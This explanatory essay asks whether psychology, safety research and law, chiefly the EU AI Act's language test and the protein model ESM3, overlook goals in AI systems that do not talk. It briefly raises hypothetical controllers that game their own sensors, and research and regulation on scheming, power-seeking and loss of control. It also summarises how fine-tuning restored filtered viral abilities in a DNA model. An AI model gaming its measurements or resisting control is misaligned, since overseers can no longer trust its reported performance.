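People see less intention in a remark if they think a machine made it. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025), 59 Mandarin speakers read short exchanges while electrodes recorded their brain activity. In one exchange, someone said they had eaten fried chicken all day, and the reply was "You ate so healthily!" Thirty of the readers believed a person had written the replies, and 29 believed an AI companion had.

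Participants then decided whether each mismatched reply was ironic, a misunderstanding, polite or something else. Those who thought an AI had written the replies chose irony significantly less often. They also had a weaker brain response of a kind researchers associate with working out what a speaker really means. Rao and colleagues conclude that people adopt only a partial intentional stance towards AI.

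Fluent language is therefore not enough to make people treat a machine as they would a person. The experiment did not test whether people see more intention in a talking machine than in a silent one, because every participant read the same replies.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is seeing a goal that isn't there, and a miss is failing to see one that is. ELIZA's users raised false alarms if they really thought the program asked its questions for a purpose. An engineer who assumed that a cooling controller had only learned habits, when it was steering cold air at its sensors, would miss a goal. Correcting one error does not correct the other, so teaching people to be sceptical of chatbots would not help them notice what goal a controller is pursuing.

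*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes the work of the psychologist Justin Barrett, who thinks evolution favoured false alarms because mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator does little harm, while missing a real predator can be fatal. This could explain why people see aims in moving triangles. But a fusion controller gives people only commands and sensor readings to react to, without words or visible movement, so its goals may be unusually easy to miss.

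That is a plausible guess, but these studies cannot confirm it. Nobody had independently established what goals, if any, the rated systems had, so a low score could mean that participants missed a goal or that they correctly judged there was none. For example, participants gave Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, a lower agency score than AlphaZero, and they may have been right.

### An experiment that could settle it

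No published study seems to compare how readily people see goals in systems that talk and systems that don't, where the systems have similar ability. Researchers could run one with two simple programs that move through a maze containing cheese. One program heads for the cheese wherever it is, while the other repeats a fixed route. Each participant would watch one program in several mazes, including some where the cheese has moved.

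Half of the participants would see a sentence with each move, such as "I'll turn left here", and the other half would see an arrow that gives the same information. The sentences would never mention cheese or a goal, and both programs would use the same wording. Participants would then bet on whether the program will go to the cheese in a new maze. A bet is more informative than a rating because people may say a program has a goal without expecting it to act on that goal.

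The invented figures below illustrate possible results. Each is the share of participants who expect the program to go to the cheese.

| Program | With sentences | With arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Heads for the cheese | 80% | 60% |
| Repeats a fixed route | 60% | 20% |

In this example, language would cut misses from 40 to 20 per cent but raise false alarms from 20 to 60 per cent. It would also make people worse at telling the programs apart, since the gap between the rows would shrink from 40 points to 20. If language raised only the false alarms, people would overestimate talking systems without overlooking silent ones. If the columns were the same, any bias towards chatbots would have to come from something other than language, such as familiarity or what people have heard about them.

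The real effect may be much smaller. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of d standard deviations four times out of five requires about 16 ÷ d² people per group. For a difference of 0.2, that is 400 people in each of the four groups. Researchers could add a version in which a separate commentator describes the moves, to test whether it matters that the words seem to come from the program itself. They should also repeat the experiment with engineers and auditors, who may judge such systems differently from the general public.

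## Do safety research and safety rules pass over systems that do not talk?

Researchers choose which AI systems to study, and regulators choose which ones developers must assess. If either group overlooked systems that don't talk, that could have larger effects than any bias among the public. Conference papers and laws show which systems the two groups have focused on.

### What safety researchers study

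In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers by title and abstract, all accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The study is mainly about how rarely safety research deals with harm to Black communities, but it also shows which topics safety researchers work on. Silva counted 2,182 safety papers in total. The yearly number rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent of that year's papers.

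Silva does not report how many of these papers studied language models. The change in topics suggests that the share has grown.

| Topic | Share of safety papers in 2020 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how models work | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Attacking, constraining or testing models | 18% | 60% |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their goals) | 17.6% | 0.6% |

Silva links the change to the move towards language models, because work on attacking and constraining models grew as companies released chatbots. Agent foundations fell from 17.6 per cent of 34 papers to 0.6 per cent of 1,282, but the number of papers hardly changed, going from six to about eight, while other work grew.

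Few of the papers focused on hidden goals in any kind of system. Only 14 of the 2,182 were mainly about scheming and deception, and two were about control, which means limiting the harm a system could do if it worked against its overseers.

The definition of safety also affects the count. Silva's method classes a paper on defending a language model against deceptive inputs as safety research, but classes the same work on a narrow image classifier as reliability research. An earlier survey by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller used a broader definition. Of the 1,882 papers in both collections that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety research, Silva's method put 27.3 per cent under safety and 63.1 per cent under reliability or general machine learning. Some papers in the second group are about conservative reinforcement learning, which discourages a system from relying on actions it has little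 evidence about. Engineers could still use that work to make controllers safer.

Some research on non-language systems counts under Silva's rules, which include studies of how networks represent information or reason, even in toy models. The work on the Sokoban network would probably qualify. The survey leaves out journals, where many engineers publish their work on controllers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. This definition does not require language, but it excludes a network that can only control a tokamak. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) builds on the first edition of that report. Silva adapted the survey's list of safety topics partly from the Singapore document, so the survey is not an independent check on what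 such agendas leave out.

### Safeguards for models of proteins and genomes

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. A protein model that completes partial sequences can't refuse in the same way, because its input doesn't show what the user intends. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that safeguards for such models have to come mostly from outside the model, such as filtering the training data, screening the outputs and restricting access.

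Many developers have given up control over access to their tools. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of these, 82.5 per cent had at least one open-source component. Among the tools classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open-source. Once anyone can download a model's weights, its developer can no longer monitor its use or screen its outputs. The analysis found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and its accessibility, so developers do not seem to restrict the riskier tools more.

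Filtering the training data gives only limited protection. The developers of Evo 2, a model that analyses and generates DNA sequences, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later trained it further on 110 such viruses, and it regained a modest ability to analyse them. Another method alters a model's weights to make further training less effective, but attackers who knew about the alteration recovered some of the restricted abilities.

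Methods for looking inside these models also lag behind those for chatbots, although researchers have extracted thousands of recognisable features from protein models. Chan and colleagues describe one model that almost always predicts the amino acid methionine at the start of a protein. Researchers traced this prediction and found that the model relied on the position alone and did not detect the methionine. Chan and colleagues consider most such findings preliminary because they show correlations rather than causes.

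These gaps mainly concern misuse, where the dangerous goal is the user's. A goal within the system becomes a concern when an automated laboratory searches for whatever scores highest on some measure, because it could produce something hazardous if the measure leaves out a danger. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has yet demonstrated such a failure in a real laboratory.

### The Commission's language test

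The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to how people use them. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which it defines as showing "significant generality" and competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act does not say how much generality is significant. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, says companies still can't be sure which models qualify.

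Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computation. When the guidelines came out, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained on that scale, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

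The Commission includes language because models can use it to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and adds that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities." It also includes models that turn text into images or video because they can produce many kinds of picture, although it thinks they usually have fewer uses than language models.

The Commission gives exceptions to the test. For example, a model that passes is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks well, and a model that fails can still qualify if it is exceptionally general.

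| Model | Training operations | Generates language? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text | 10²⁴ | Yes | Likely |
| Trained on text, with a narrow range of skills | 10²² | Yes | No |
| Transcribes speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, if it does little else well |
| Plays chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No | No, if it does little else well |
| Models weather or physical systems | 10²⁴ | No | No, if it does little else well |

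The European Commission excludes weather and game-playing models because they fail its language test and because their narrow range confirms that they are not general-purpose. A chess network would therefore remain outside the rules even without the language test. The Commission gives no example of a model that fails the test but still qualifies as general-purpose, so it is hard to tell how general a system without language would have to be.

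Many controllers would also be too small to qualify. The small DIII-D fusion controller has about 38,000 weights (132 × 256 + 256 × 18), roughly 26,000 times fewer than a billion.

The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Developers of general-purpose models must document their models for the authorities and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

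According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. They must test these models, including by trying to make them fail, and they must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that level. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply.

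### A protein model outside the rules

The language test matters most for large models that specialise in one field. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, which fills in missing information about a protein's sequence, structure or function. ESM3 can therefore do many tasks within biology, but it does not generate human language.

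The Act's annex on systemic risk lists biological sequences among the kinds of input and output that the Commission should consider, but the Commission can apply the annex only to models that already count as general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 is not meaningfully regulated under the Act, even though they think it could make several steps towards a biological weapon easier. Their risk ratings are their own judgements, not measurements, and they cite other researchers who think such tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

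The smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion weights, seems to have taken far less computation to train than Qureshi and colleagues report. They say it took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 771 billion tokens, or units of data. A common estimate of six operations per weight per token gives about 6.5 × 10²¹, well below the Commission's threshold. The published figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion weights. If so, the smallest version fails both parts of the test. It is also the only version that anyone can download, since the larger ones are available only through an online service that filters for safety.

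Not all of the proposed remedies would cover both versions of ESM3. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission could broaden or remove the language requirement in its guidelines. That would help with the largest version, but the downloadable one would still fall below the computation threshold. They also suggest that the Commission could interpret the EU AI Act broadly enough to designate ESM3 directly, or that lawmakers could let it designate risky models whether or not they are general-purpose. Either change could cover both versions. A fourth option is to use other laws, such as EU export controls, though these do not currently list biological AI models.

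Designation would not guarantee thorough testing. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, developers already covered by the rules have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks.

### Rules that depend on use

Other parts of the Act apply to controllers and ranking systems whether or not they produce language. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists high-risk uses such as safety components in transport and in robot-assisted surgery. It also lists software that scores exams, ranks job applicants or assesses credit, much of which produces only numbers or rankings. A cooling controller that only saves electricity might not count as a safety component, but one that keeps a hazardous machine from overheating could.

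The Act also bans harmful AI-based manipulation, whether or not the system uses words. The ban has applied since February 2025. In principle it could cover a recommender that manipulates its users, though an authority would have to show harm.

In 2026 the EU postponed the main requirements for most high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline from its research service, the rules for listed uses such as critical infrastructure and hiring will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, the Commission can fine the developer of a large language model for breaking the general-purpose rules, while the high-risk rules for a safety controller are still at least a year away. The delay also affects high-risk systems that use language, so it is not evidence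 of a bias against systems that produce none.

### Rules in the United States

Executive Order 14110, which US President Biden signed in 2023, set a stricter reporting threshold for biological models than for general ones. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* treats chatbots and biological design tools as separate categories of AI for biology. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes that the order is no longer in force.

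Safeguards on the most advanced models are now mostly voluntary, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. A 2025 California law, SB 53, sets duties for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law also defines these models by the breadth of their training data and the range of tasks they can do, but it does not require them to produce language. The protein model ESM3 would fall far below the law's computing threshold.

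Federal biosecurity rules focus more on experiments and materials than on AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* says no single federal law governs the whole area. A White House policy of July 2026 restricts federal support for some dangerous research on pathogens. Another policy requires screening of DNA orders in federally funded science, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that this policy does not cover other buyers. Rocco's *ARI endorses bipartisan legislation to screen gene synthesis orders* says a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would make all companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders and check their customers' identities.

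A DNA supplier that screens orders can apply the same checks whether a person, a chatbot or a protein model designed the sequence. Under such rules, nobody has to decide which models are general, but the rules would not affect a fusion controller or a recommender.

### A sensible proxy or an accident of attention?

There is a good case for using language as a sign of generality. People can give a language model a new task by describing it, whereas a chess network accepts only a position as input. Checking for language is also easier than measuring a model's range directly, which would take many evaluations. The Commission wanted conditions that small developers could check for themselves.

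Language also makes a model easier to misuse. In one study that Chan and colleagues cite, novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Another study, with 153 participants, found no significant improvement in novices' completion of laboratory tasks. A protein model alone is less useful to someone who doesn't know what to ask it for. But a language model can now operate specialist tools for a user, so Chan and colleagues recommend testing the language model together with those tools instead of alone.

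Attention has clearly shaped the law as well. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. The Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, and the Parliament gives the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini as examples of models it covers. Lawmakers may have added the chapter because chatbots distracted them, or because they noticed a new kind of system that the original categories didn't fit. The psychological evidence doesn't show that people overlook goals in silent systems, so we can't use it to choose between these explanations.

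The annex mentions biological sequences, which suggests that lawmakers were aware of models without language. ESM3 falls outside the rules because the Act requires a model to be general before the Commission can consider whether it is dangerous, and the Commission uses language as its main sign of generality. Although language is a reasonable proxy for how many things a model can do, it is a poor proxy for how much harm the model could cause.

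A large robot controller that had learned hundreds of unrelated tasks without using language would be a clearer test of the rules. The Commission's exception should bring it within the rules. If the Commission excluded it because it couldn't produce text, that would be much better evidence of a bias towards systems that talk.

### Does any rule ask about goals?

The AI Act defines an AI system as one that works towards "explicit or implicit objectives", and its definition covers predictions, recommendations and decisions. That wording could describe the goals of a recommender or a controller, but the definition only determines which systems the Act covers. It does not require anyone to identify those systems' objectives.

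The EU comes closest to addressing goals in its rules for models with systemic risk. The European Commission counts loss of control over a model among these risks. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers should consider tendencies such as pursuing goals, seeking power and resisting changes to goals. These provisions do not cover a chess network or a plasma controller, because neither is a general-purpose model.

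The Act will require developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, allow human oversight, and show that their systems are accurate and robust. A developer could test for a wrong goal as part of this work, especially by checking how the system behaves in unfamiliar conditions, but the Act does not specifically require such a test. The European standards bodies are still writing most of the standards that will detail these duties, and they could include one. Without it, a cooling controller that chilled only its own sensors could get a perfect accuracy score if accuracy were measured from those sensors' readings.
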